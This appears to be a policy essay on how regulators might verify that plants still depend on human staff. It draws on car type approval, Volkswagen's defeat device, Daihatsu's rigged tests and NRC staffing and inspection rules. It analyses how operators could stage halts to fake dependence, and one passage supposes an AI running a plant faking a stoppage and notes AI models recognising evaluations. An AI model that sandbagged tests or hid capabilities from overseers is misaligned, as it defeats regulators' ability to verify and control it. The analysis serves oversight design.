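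France and Germany were among the countries that pressed Tesla for changes. Tesla tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It also reduced how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car to go, from 50 percent to 10 percent. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission confirmed the system needed further safety changes before it could receive EU-wide approval.

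The speed margin shows how easily a built-in limit can change. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Tesla delivers the change as an over-the-air software update and RDW saw no need to amend the approval. The cars are presumably as capable of breaking the speed limit as they were before the update. Another update could extend the time that a driver may look away, or remove the driver monitor. To track such changes, Regulation 171 requires the relevant software to have an identification number and the manufacturer to notify the authority of modifications. This depends on the manufacturer's cooperation, which RDW can reasonably expect from a company that wants to keep selling cars.

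The exemption could also change the general rule. If member states authorise the system, EU law obliges the Commission to start adapting the rules the system did not fit, which here means proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC objected that a committee meeting in private would in effect set policy on hands-off driving for the whole continent. An autonomy limit with a similar exemption for new technology might not last long, since the limit would be meant to restrain new technology.

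### Safety cases in place of fixed tests

In June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted rules for cars that need no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly so that they apply to vehicles without the usual driver controls.

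UN Regulation 185, one of the new rules, is not based mainly on fixed tests. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) record Japan's representative explaining that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control hazards, and auditors examine whether it works. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

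A likely reason for this approach is that no list of tests could cover everything a driverless car might meet. Experts had some trouble even defining a road user. One from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and according to GlobalAutoRegs some of the others questioned whether cars should then have to respond to insects. Under Regulation 171, the driver makes up for what the tests leave out. UNECE accepts that an assistance system may not manage to follow every country's traffic rules, because the driver stays involved and compensates for this. A driverless car has no driver to do so, so its manufacturer has to argue that it has found and dealt with the important hazards, and the authority has to judge that argument.

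Companies can also prepare for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Auditing the design at least gives officials a chance to ask what else the software does.

A regulator enforcing an autonomy limit could similarly ask the operator to write a dependence case. It would list the tasks that people do, explain why no machine on the site could do them, and estimate how quickly output would fall if those people stopped working. Auditors would then check it for mistakes. The audited case would be more informative than a payroll, and probably more so than one short test.

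A plant operator's case that its machines cannot run the plant without staff would be harder to trust than a car manufacturer's safety case. The manufacturer has to show that its system can drive safely, and it can use millions of kilometres of good driving as evidence. The plant operator could make its case more convincing by omitting information, and auditors who did not know about a robot would find nothing wrong with a document that left it out.

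### Approving a facility

An approval under Regulation 171 is good evidence that a car warns its driver and then stops, but not that the car would have been unable to continue. Testers could check this by disabling the driver monitor on a closed track and seeing how far the car got. A safety regulator has little reason to require this test for approval, because it wants the car to stop when nobody is supervising, regardless of how well the car could have driven on.

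Some other parts of the procedure would need to be reversed. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about what the system can do, because a company selling cars is tempted to exaggerate. An operator under an autonomy limit would instead be tempted to understate its system's abilities. The regulation also makes the manufacturer guard against unauthorised changes to the system, but in a plant, the company responsible for preventing such changes might be the one that wanted to make them.

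The yearly report also does not have to include how often drivers overrode the system, which would be the most useful figure for judging dependence. If many drivers almost never had to intervene, the car would depend on them almost entirely because it was built to stop without them. The equivalent figure for a factory would be how often workers did something that the machines had failed to do.

Type approval is efficient because one examination can cover thousands of copies. RDW's 18 months of work covered nearly 40,000 cars within about two months of the approval. A large chip plant or data centre may have no exact copy, so the regulator would have to test the plant itself rather than a sample, and the operator would lose production if the plant stopped. Even two plants with identical machines could differ in whether they depended on their staff, because they might have different stocks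 of spare parts or different remote operators.

A plant also changes more than a car model does. An authority can review each modification to a car because the manufacturer makes the same change to thousands of vehicles. A fab might replace equipment and revise its software every week, and each revision could make some of its workers unnecessary, so an approval that was correct when issued might be wrong within a few months.

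Type approval would better suit the mass-produced parts of a facility. A regulator could approve a model of robot that stopped working after a set number of hours unless a person authorised it to continue, much as some rules let a boiler run unattended only for a limited time. It could do the same for chips or control software. Officials could take robots from the production line and test whether they stopped, and engineers could try to make them continue without authorisation. The results would apply to every robot of that design, at least until the next software update. But a plant could still use robots that nobody had submitted for approval, and the regulator would have to go inside to find them.

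## Why poor performance in a test does not prove incapacity

Searching a plant for hidden robots takes time and may miss them, so a regulator might prefer to send the staff home for a month and see whether production stops. If production continues, the plant can run for a month without those people. If it stops, the regulator learns much less, because the operator may have shut down a plant that could have run without its staff.

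Doctors have a similar problem when they test the hearing of a conscript who does not want to join the army. A conscript who repeats whispered words correctly must have heard them, but one who stays silent may be deaf or may be pretending not to hear.

### The argument step by step

Success in a test shows only the ability that was tested. A plant that runs for a month without its staff is able to do so, provided that nobody secretly helped, for example by controlling the machines from another city. This does not prove that the plant could last a year.

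Failing a test shows that the tested party lacks an ability only if it tried to succeed and had a fair chance. Most testers can assume that it tried. Tesla badly wanted RDW's approval, so if its cars had kept drifting out of their lanes during RDW's tests, RDW could have concluded that they were bad at staying in lane.

Under an autonomy limit, a plant that keeps running without its staff may lose its licence. An operator with hidden autonomous capacity therefore has a motive for a staged halt, which is a stop that it arranges during a withdrawal test to make the plant look dependent on them. Staging a halt takes little skill. The operator could switch off one control program, let a store of parts run out, or have a machine report a fault that only an absent technician is allowed to clear.

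A halt is weak evidence that a plant needs its staff. The strength of that evidence depends on how often plants with a hidden ability to run without staff halt, compared with plants that need people. If both kinds halt nearly every time, the regulator should believe roughly what it believed before the test, and should not conclude from the halt that the plant is probably hiding something.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

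An operator can stage a halt only if it knows that a test is under way. This is obvious in a withdrawal test, because the staff have gone. Volkswagen's task was harder because its cars had to detect an emissions test by themselves.

The test measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are air pollutants, while the car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels had software that detected the test and turned the full emissions controls on only during it. In normal driving the controls worked less well, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. American law calls such software a "defeat device" and prohibits it.

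The study that exposed the software began as an attempt by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, recalled in a set of slides that they had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and that "serendipity played a major role".

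In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University checked that three diesel cars had no fault codes, then fitted them with portable equipment that measured their exhaust as they drove. The cars followed five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. Two of them also took the standard test on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator. The university's news service, WVU Today (2015), later identified the two cars with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

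| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the legal limit | NOx on the rollers |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen that treats its exhaust with urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Third car, also using urea | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road, where it was about 10 times the limit | Not part of this test |

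The team also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit but were below it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

These numbers did not prove that anyone had cheated. Hills make an engine work harder, and even the third car did badly on the mountain road. Cold starts did not explain the results, however. Engines usually emit more NOx when they start cold, but the cars on the road had started warm, which should have lowered their emissions. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. ICCT alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem and gave the results to the California regulator and EPA, which investigated further. EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the date on the study. According to MIT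 News, more than 11 million cars had the device.

The Volkswagen case is consistent with the claim that success in a test shows an ability. The company's cars passed in the laboratory because their emissions controls could meet the limit, at least under those conditions. The mistake was to assume that the cars would use the same controls on the road.

### What Europe changed

The European Union has tested cars on the road as well as in the laboratory since 2017. ICCT (2014) mentions a European Commission working group that was preparing to add on-road emissions tests to type approval even before the scandal. Software that detects rollers and a fixed sequence of speeds is much less useful in ordinary traffic.

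Two other reforms deal with cars after approval. In-service checks measure the emissions of cars that customers have been driving, which can catch a manufacturer that submitted an unusually clean sample. Market surveillance rules that have applied since September 2020 also require national authorities to test some of the vehicles already on sale. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car, so the authority that approved a car is no longer the only one checking it.

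A gap between laboratory and on-road emissions still needs careful interpretation. MIT News reported a study in which diesels from ten manufacturers emitted up to 16 times more on the road than in regulatory tests without breaking any EU law. The ICCT later analysed European diesels built before on-road testing began. It found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages, and took these as a sign that a defeat device was likely. Courts may want stronger evidence. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that drivers had brought against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën, as Vimal (2026) reported in *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling*. According to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*, some limited breaches and possible compensation were still under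 review.

These reforms would help less with an autonomy limit. A car with a defeat device pollutes whenever somebody drives it, so anyone with the right equipment can measure the violation in ordinary use. Checks during a plant's normal operation would find a hidden capacity to run without staff only if the operator was using it to save on wages, perhaps on night shifts.

### Faking success and faking inability

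More recently, Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests, mostly for cars it supplied to Toyota (Fortune, 2023). An independent panel then found 174 more irregularities, in 25 categories of test and 64 models, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was producing.

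Some of the misconduct was false reporting, such as wrong test speeds. In other cases Daihatsu tested something different from what it sold. Several models had a different airbag control unit in the test than in production. Toyota later disclosed its own cases, including crash tests in which a timer set off the airbags. Such a test can show that an inflated airbag protects a dummy, but not that the car's sensors would inflate it in time.

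Most of the cars seem to have been safe anyway. Daihatsu tested them again, and Toyota reported that they met the standards, apart from one model whose doors might not unlock as the law requires after a side collision. An outside testing company reviewed the results. The rigged tests were still poor evidence about the cars, even when their conclusions were right. A plant operator could similarly rig a withdrawal test by loading a simpler version of the control software just before it. The plant might then really stop, but the regulator would have tested it with software used only for the test.

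Volkswagen and Daihatsu faked success in tests. An operator trying to evade an autonomy limit would instead fake inability, which is easier. To fake success, a company needs something that can pass the test, even if it is a different airbag unit or a control system that it normally turns down. A regulator can make that harder with a longer or more demanding test. An operator that wants to fail only has to stop the facility, and a more demanding test gives it more moments when stopping would look plausible.

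The pressure on employees would also be reversed. The chair of the Daihatsu panel described the company's attitude as "No failure can be forgiven", according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. If a company were hiding a plant's capacity to run without staff, its employees would be under pressure not to let the plant keep running during the test.

### A worked example

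In this illustrative example, a regulator is responsible for 1,000 plants and thinks each has a 20 percent chance of having hidden autonomous capacity. It therefore expects 200 concealing plants and 800 dependent ones. In a withdrawal test, dependent plants halt 95 percent of the time. In the other 5 percent of cases they keep running until the test ends, perhaps because they had unusually large stocks. Concealing plants stage a halt 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent they keep running because the operator made a mistake or decided not to pretend.

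The regulator can also physically search a plant. A search finds hidden capacity at 60 percent of plants that have it, and gives a false alarm at 5 percent of plants that do depend on staff.

| Result | Concealing plants | Dependent plants | Chance that a plant with this result has hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Halts in the withdrawal test | 180 | 760 | 19.1% |
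| Keeps running in the withdrawal test | 20 | 40 | 33.3% |
| Search alone finds nothing | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Search alone raises an alarm | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Halts, and a search then finds nothing | 72 | 722 | 9.1% |

If a plant halts when staff are withdrawn, the chance that it has hidden capacity falls only from 20 percent to about 19 percent, because 180 of the 940 plants that halt could have kept running. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 9.5 percent, even though the search misses four in ten plants with hidden capacity. If the plant halts and the search finds nothing, the chance is 9.1 percent, so the withdrawal test adds very little to the search.

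The general rule is to multiply the odds of hidden capacity by the rate at which concealing plants produce the observed result, divided by the rate at which dependent plants do. The odds start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. For a halt, the ratio of the two rates is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds barely change. For a search that finds nothing, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Even a mediocre search can be more informative than a withdrawal test, because its result depends less on what the operator wants the regulator to see.

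The same test would be excellent if operators did not fake halts. If plants with hidden capacity halted only 5 percent of the time, the ratio would be about 0.05, and a halt would lower the chance of hidden capacity from 20 percent to 1.3 percent.

A plant that keeps running throughout the test has a one in three chance of hidden capacity. It has shown that it can run for the length of the test, but two thirds of such plants would have stopped soon afterwards. The regulator would have good reason to search the plants that kept running before the others.

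The last row of the table also assumes that plants that stage a convincing halt are no better than other concealing plants at hiding capacity from a search. A careful operator would probably be good at both. If so, a search would find less than 60 percent of the hidden capacity among the plants that halted, and the true figure would be above 9.1 percent.

### Reasons an operator might not pretend

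**Penalties.** The law could punish a staged halt much more severely than hidden capacity itself, but this works only if the regulator has another way to detect the pretence. Suppose admitting to hidden capacity would cost an operator $1 billion in lost business, and the regulator catches 5 percent of staged halts. If it catches an operator, that operator loses the same business and also pays a fine. The fine would have to exceed $19 billion for honesty to be cheaper on average. If the regulator caught half of all staged halts, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough.

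A government could also reduce what operators lose by declaring their capacity. If they lost only $100 million, perhaps because they could remove the machines and keep their licence, the fine needed at a 5 percent detection rate would fall to $1.9 billion. The car cases are a reason not to expect too much from penalties alone. Defeat devices were already illegal when Volkswagen installed them, and Japanese law already allowed the authorities to revoke approvals obtained by fraud.

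An insider might report a staged halt. Daihatsu discovered its rigged collision tests after a whistleblower report, according to Claims Journal (2023). But the earliest case the panel found dated from 1989, 34 years earlier, so a regulator could not count on a timely report.

A secret is much more likely to be reported when many people know it. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 100 people would have a 63 percent chance of coming out that year, compared with 5 percent for one shared by five people. Installing a hall full of robots takes electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. Programming existing robots to do more, or arranging for the plant to stop during a test, might take only a few people. An AI system that ran the plant might fake a stoppage without telling anyone. Some AI models already show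 signs of recognising evaluations. In a 2026 system card, a published account of a model's tests and risks, Anthropic described the rates of such awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant".

The staff may not want to report anything either. If a plant's need for staff is faked, their jobs depend on the pretence, and exposing it might close the plant. A law could offer rewards large enough to make up for this, or guarantee the wages of anyone who lost a job after reporting. With either measure, their reports could be good evidence against large physical installations, though still weak evidence against software.

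An operator with hidden capacity has to pay for machines it does not fully use and workers it does not need. A company that wanted only to save money would have little reason to buy robots and leave them idle. It would be more likely to use them, and checks during normal operation might then find them. Expensive, idle capacity is therefore less likely in an ordinary business, and the regulator can reasonably start with a figure lower than 20 percent for such a business.

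Cost is much less of an obstacle when the capacity is cheap to hold. An operator may own enough robots for a legitimate reason, such as handling busy periods, and need only a software update to run without people. The operator loses production during the halt, but losing a few weeks' output is minor compared with losing a licence. A longer test would increase the operator's losses, but it would cost the dependent plants just as much.

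All three pressures reduce the number of concealing plants that stage a halt. If half of the 200 operators in the example let their plants run as a result, 95 concealing plants would halt instead of 180, assuming that 5 percent of those allowed to run stopped anyway. The chance of hidden capacity after a halt would fall to 11 percent. If nine operators in ten let their plants run, it would fall to 3.4 percent, and the withdrawal test would be better than the search. A regulator would rarely know which of these figures to believe. The operators who still pretended would probably include any who were keeping the capacity to use against other people, since fines and lost production would matter least to them.

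## How nuclear regulators decide whether a plant needs its operators

Companies that design nuclear reactors gain by showing that their plants need few or no operators, because operators are expensive. This is the opposite of the motive of a company that might stage a halt to hide that its factory is autonomous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has had to develop ways of testing the designers' claims.

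### The minimum crew

The NRC's staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), dates from 1983. According to NRC, it was a response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and was meant to ensure that running reactors had enough licensed people on shift. The rule sets the size of the crew by counting reactors and control rooms. These are the minimums that eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, gives for a plant with all its reactors running:

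| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

While a reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. An inspector can check this by counting people and looking at their licences.

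These numbers don't depend on how much a reactor does by itself. A plant with hundreds of manual valves must have the same crew as one that handles most emergencies automatically. Like the two-person train rule, 50.54(m) requires people to be present whether or not the machine depends on them.

### Justifying a smaller crew

A company that wants a smaller crew can ask for an exemption. Under NRC guidance, reviewers must verify that the applicant's staffing plan and supporting analyses justify it. The NRC expects automation and new designs to change the size of crews and what they do, so a staffing table based on older reactors may not suit newer plants.

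The analysis starts with the functions that keep the plant safe, such as removing heat from the fuel. Engineers assign each function to people, to automatic equipment, or to a natural process, such as hot water rising and carrying heat away without a pump. They then do a task analysis for each function assigned to people, listing the steps, the information each step requires, the time needed and the time available.

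Suppose three reactors develop faults at once. Each fault takes one operator 10 minutes to handle, and all three must be handled within 20 minutes. One operator could not do 30 minutes of work in that time, but two could. A real analysis would also have to allow for the time operators spend noticing the alarms, working out what they mean and checking each other's work.

People under pressure may not behave as the calculation assumes, so the applicant then tests the proposed crew in a simulator. The American company NuScale did this for a plant with 12 small reactors and one control room. The NRC's staffing table only goes up to three reactors. By that table, 12 reactors spread across four ordinary sites, each with three reactors and two control rooms, would need 32 licensed operators on every shift. NuScale first proposed six for its whole plant and later three, and the NRC accepted the three-person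 crew in 2021.

NuScale tested the plan by giving trained crews heavy workloads in a simulator of the shared control room, with problems in several reactors at once. Observers assessed whether the crews completed the important tasks in time, how hard they had to work, and whether they understood the state of the plant. The crews did well enough to satisfy the NRC. The reactor design helped a great deal, because the reactors can shut down and cool themselves in the accidents they are designed to withstand, which removes the operators' most urgent work.

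These trials showed that three operators were enough, but not that three were necessary, since NuScale had no need to find out how badly a crew of two would do. A regulator enforcing an autonomy limit would want to know the smallest crew that could keep the plant running. It could keep removing people from a simulator exercise until something went wrong, without interrupting production, but employees who wanted the plant to look dependent on them could perform badly on purpose.

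The simulator could also be misleading. According to eCFR, the NRC's newest licensing rules require a company that uses a simulator for operators' examinations to test the simulator's performance throughout its life, and to correct any discrepancies or justify leaving them. This works when the regulator knows what the real plant contains. If a company omitted its idle robots from a simulated factory, the simulated factory would stop when the staff left, even if the robots could have kept the real one running, and nothing in the simulator would reveal the omission.

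Staffing validation is still developing. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing*, a February 2026 slide deck, lists it and alternatives to the minimum crew among the new considerations the agency expects advanced reactors to raise.

### Plants that are safe without operators

The NRC completed those newest rules, called Part 53, in 2026 (NRC, 2026). Part 53 divides nuclear plants into two classes according to whether they need people to limit the harm from an accident. Plants that do are called "interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities", and the rest are "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", whose safety cases never rely on human action.

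To be in the second class, a design must meet five criteria from eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. The right-hand column gives a similar question a regulator could ask about a chip plant's output.

| What the applicant must show | Similar question about a chip plant |
|---|---|
| The plant meets its safety performance criteria without relying on human action for credited event mitigation. | Can the plant keep making chips without human action? |
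| Probabilistic or other systematic risk assessments show that the plant meets the criteria for each analysed event without relying on people for acceptable mitigation. | Which failures would stop production, and how likely is each within the test period? |
| The analysis of functions, and of who or what performs them, shows that no function required for safety relies on credited human action. | Which production tasks can only people do? |
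| The plant responds to events using only safety features that credible human errors cannot make unavailable, and that do not credibly require manual operation when equipment fails. | When a machine breaks, can the plant recover without a person? |
| Assessments of human actions find no important ones that the plant needs for adequate defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection. | Are there people whose absence would matter only if a backup also failed? |

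The fourth criterion requires that the plant can do without people and that people cannot impair its defences by mistake. A tank that floods the reactor by gravity needs nobody to start a pump, but it would not help if a technician had left its valve shut, so the design would need some protection against that error.

eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires the applicant to describe the roles of people and automation in normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and modifications. The applicant must also analyse the safety functions and assign each one to human action, automation, or the physical features of the plant. The staffing plan, which the NRC must approve, must cover maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry, fire brigades, engineering and security as well as the control room.

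A plant in the first class must support its proposed number of operators with studies of how people would work there. The requirements are lighter for a self-reliant plant, whose safety does not depend on operators, but its plan must still provide enough of them to monitor the reactors continually and keep somebody responsible for the reactors at all times.

Operators at self-reliant plants have a different legal status from ordinary operators. An ordinary operator takes an NRC-approved examination and receives a personal licence, which lasts six years and requires a medical examination every two years. At a self-reliant plant, the regulation itself grants a general licence to anyone whose job may involve the controls. The company trains and examines these people under NRC-approved programmes and reports their names once a year. They must be able to interpret the plant's data, direct maintenance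 workers, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. The plant must let them start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work.

The company must also ensure that the design continues to meet the five criteria. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, it must maintain the staffing in its approved plan. An autonomy limit could copy both duties by requiring the company to keep its plant dependent on people and to maintain an approved crew. It would be much easier to check that the crew is in place than that the plant still depends on people.

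### Productive without people

A plant can be safe without staff and still need them to keep producing electricity. A self-reliant reactor might respond to every serious fault by shutting down, cooling itself and staying off until a technician arrives. It could meet all five criteria even though its output, Q(t), fell to zero at the first such fault. Conversely, an older reactor might keep generating electricity for some time after its crew walked out, even though its safety case depends on them. Withdrawing the crew to test this would be reckless, so a regulator cannot use a withdrawal test at some plants whose dependence on staff it might want to measure.

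NRC staff have a working definition that is closer to what an autonomy limit would need. NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a staff document and not an official position, describes an autonomous plant as one that can generally operate and carry out its safety functions without a human operator and with little or no communication. The plant also compensates for failures without outside intervention. A remotely operated plant has human operators outside its boundary, who may control several plants from one place.

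The communication condition deals with the control room 500 kilometres away, because a plant that works only while connected may have people at the other end. The failure condition excludes a plant that runs only until something breaks. But the definition sets no time limit and lists no supplies, and a reactor would eventually need new fuel. The definition also refers only to operators. A chip plant's technicians may be harder to replace than its control room staff, so an autonomy limit would have to cover both.

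Part 53 already allows machines to make some production decisions. It permits a power plant to vary its output to match demand on the grid, which is called load following, if an automatic system can refuse a demand that might endanger the plant. It also drops the usual requirement that a qualified operator monitor such changes in power.

The NRC has proposed going further for microreactors, very small reactors that might be built in a factory and installed at a remote site. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May, would create a new Part 57. According to an NRC summary, applicants could include design features and operating programmes that enable off-site or autonomous operation, and the staffing rules would reflect the smaller role of operators. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might be able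 to oversee a whole fleet.

Having one operator oversee several reactors could reduce the number of people very quickly. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, ignoring holidays and training. An ordinary single reactor with four licensed posts therefore needs about 17 people. If one operator at a time oversaw 20 microreactors, 4.2 people would cover all of them, or about one fifth of a person per reactor. All 20 might still depend on their operators, who would number only four or five.

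Plants might also reduce or remove other staff. The NRC staff tables record that several potential applicants want fire brigades smaller than the traditional five people. Industry representatives said that microreactors should be able to run with limited, intermittent or no staff on site because of their safety features.

Part 57 still appears to be a proposal. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* gives 15 June 2026 as the comment deadline and notes that the NRC asked specific questions about remote and autonomous operation. In October 2026, Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* reported that the agency had completed a different rule, described as the first major change to reactor regulations since President Trump ordered faster reviews. NRC staff had planned to develop long-term guidance on reviewing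 autonomous operation by summer 2027. The older rules may also change, since the NRC has proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

### Evidence that an operator would withhold

The NRC's method relies on applicants wanting to prove that their plants need few people. NuScale paid for simulator trials because a smaller crew would make its plant cheaper to run. The NRC mainly has to check that an applicant has not exaggerated what its machines can do, and it can refuse a smaller crew if the evidence is poor.

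A company under an autonomy limit gains by understating what its machines can do, and it could fill in the same documents in a way that is narrowly honest but still misleads the regulator. The function analysis records who or what the designer has assigned to each task, so it can list a technician even if the plant's software could do the job equally well. For every task assigned to a person, a regulator would have to ask what else on the site could do it and how long the change would take.

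The NRC can require a full crew until an applicant shows that fewer people would be safe. An autonomy regulator could not simply reverse this presumption. If it treated every plant as autonomous until the operator proved otherwise, the operator would have to prove that no machine could do the work, which is difficult even when true.

A partial remedy is to compare the company's submissions to the regulator with what it tells customers and investors. A data centre company may assure customers that its site can run through a pandemic with nobody there, or tell investors how much labour its new robots will save. These claims may be exaggerated, since customers and investors reward the company for claiming independence from staff, but a large discrepancy would still justify an inspection.

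The regulator could also make executives answer in writing. The NRC can require a licence holder to submit statements under oath when it is considering whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. An oath makes a lie easier to punish once discovered but does little to help discover it, so the NRC also keeps its own inspectors at each plant.

### Resident inspectors

Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work full-time at a nuclear plant. The NRC says the company must give them office space on the site. They can enter the plant at any hour, attend meetings, read records and watch people work, so they see much more ordinary activity than a visitor who comes for a week.

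Companies must give inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once the inspectors have identified themselves and complied with the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. NRC lawyers interpreted this to mean that a company could require an inspector to take a reasonable training course, or to have an escort while learning the site, if it required the same of its own staff.

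FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* also requires the company to ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the plant, unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, a guard at the gate could phone the control room so that everybody was at their posts when the inspector got there.

Defining inspectors' access by comparison with regular employees would be a weakness under an autonomy limit, because a hall where only robots work might have no regular employees, and a company could argue that the inspector had no right to enter it. The law should instead give access to every part of the site, including rooms that the company says are empty. It should also cover the control software, because an inspector can see a server every day without learning what it can do.

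Under the oversight system it introduced in 2000, the NRC grades the problems its inspectors find by colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Where the agency can calculate the risk, it estimates how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and one of more than one in ten thousand is red. More serious findings bring more inspections. An autonomy regulator could grade its findings similarly, by how many extra days the plant could run without staff.

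The NRC has reduced its inspections. It estimated that the basic inspection programme took 2,165 hours per site each year when it began and about 2,000 hours before the latest changes. In 2025, staff told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples under each procedure instead of a somewhat larger "nominal" number, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In March 2026, the NRC announced revisions that it expected to cut the hours by another 38 percent, which would reduce 2,000 hours a year to about 1,240, or 24 a week for the whole site. The revisions eliminated five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved their most important parts into other procedures. Each operating plant keeps two resident inspectors.

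Security inspections shrank too. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported that the staff had proposed cutting security inspection hours by about half. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) lists the procedures the agency retired in April, including those on access control and security training. Cybersecurity inspections went from every two years to every three. These checks might be some of the most valuable for an autonomy limit, because they concern who can enter the plant and who can send it commands.

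The NRC explained its proposals by saying that plants had performed well and that some areas took a lot of inspection time but produced very few findings. Nilsen wrote in *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN report on the proposals, that they could allow more self-policing by the industry. The NRC may be right about reactor safety, where two decades of operating records give it other evidence. But a lack of findings can also mean that companies behave because inspectors are there, or that the inspectors are missing something. Inspections for hidden autonomous capacity would probably find nothing at nearly every plant for years, even if they worked well, so an agency that cut inspections for producing few findings would soon cut these too.

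### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack and dissolved more than 15 centimetres of steel. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the water. Its designers meant it to resist corrosion, not to withstand the pressure alone.

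The corrosion had probably gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors, so workers had to change them far more often than normal, and deposits built up on the air coolers. During a shutdown in 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured streaks on the vessel. NRC inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not recognise what they meant, and the agency had rated the plant's performance as good. After the corrosion was discovered, the agency graded the problem red.

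FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which ran the plant, had also misled the NRC. In 2001 the agency asked operators of similar reactors about cracks and wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. It let Davis-Besse run until February 2002, partly because of the company's answers about earlier inspections. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million.

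The inspectors already had evidence that they did not connect, so more access might not have helped. Inspectors looking for hidden autonomous capacity would need to know its possible signs in ordinary work, such as technicians who rarely have anything to repair, spare parts that disappear on shifts when nobody is there to fit them, or machines that signal for help and then continue before anyone arrives. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so somebody would also have to compare them over months.

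Davis-Besse was in some ways an easier case than a hidden robot hall would be. FirstEnergy did not know how large the hole was and would have wanted to fix it, because the company was about to lose a reactor. A company hiding robots would know where they were and could keep inspectors away from them. The NRC's resident inspectors mostly check equipment that the company has declared, whereas finding undeclared equipment is closer to what international nuclear inspectors do.

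## How arms-control inspectors look for undeclared capacity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check whether countries are keeping their promises not to build nuclear weapons. Each country declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They also look for anything the country left out, as a regulator would have to look for robots that a company had not declared.

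### What inspectors missed in Iraq

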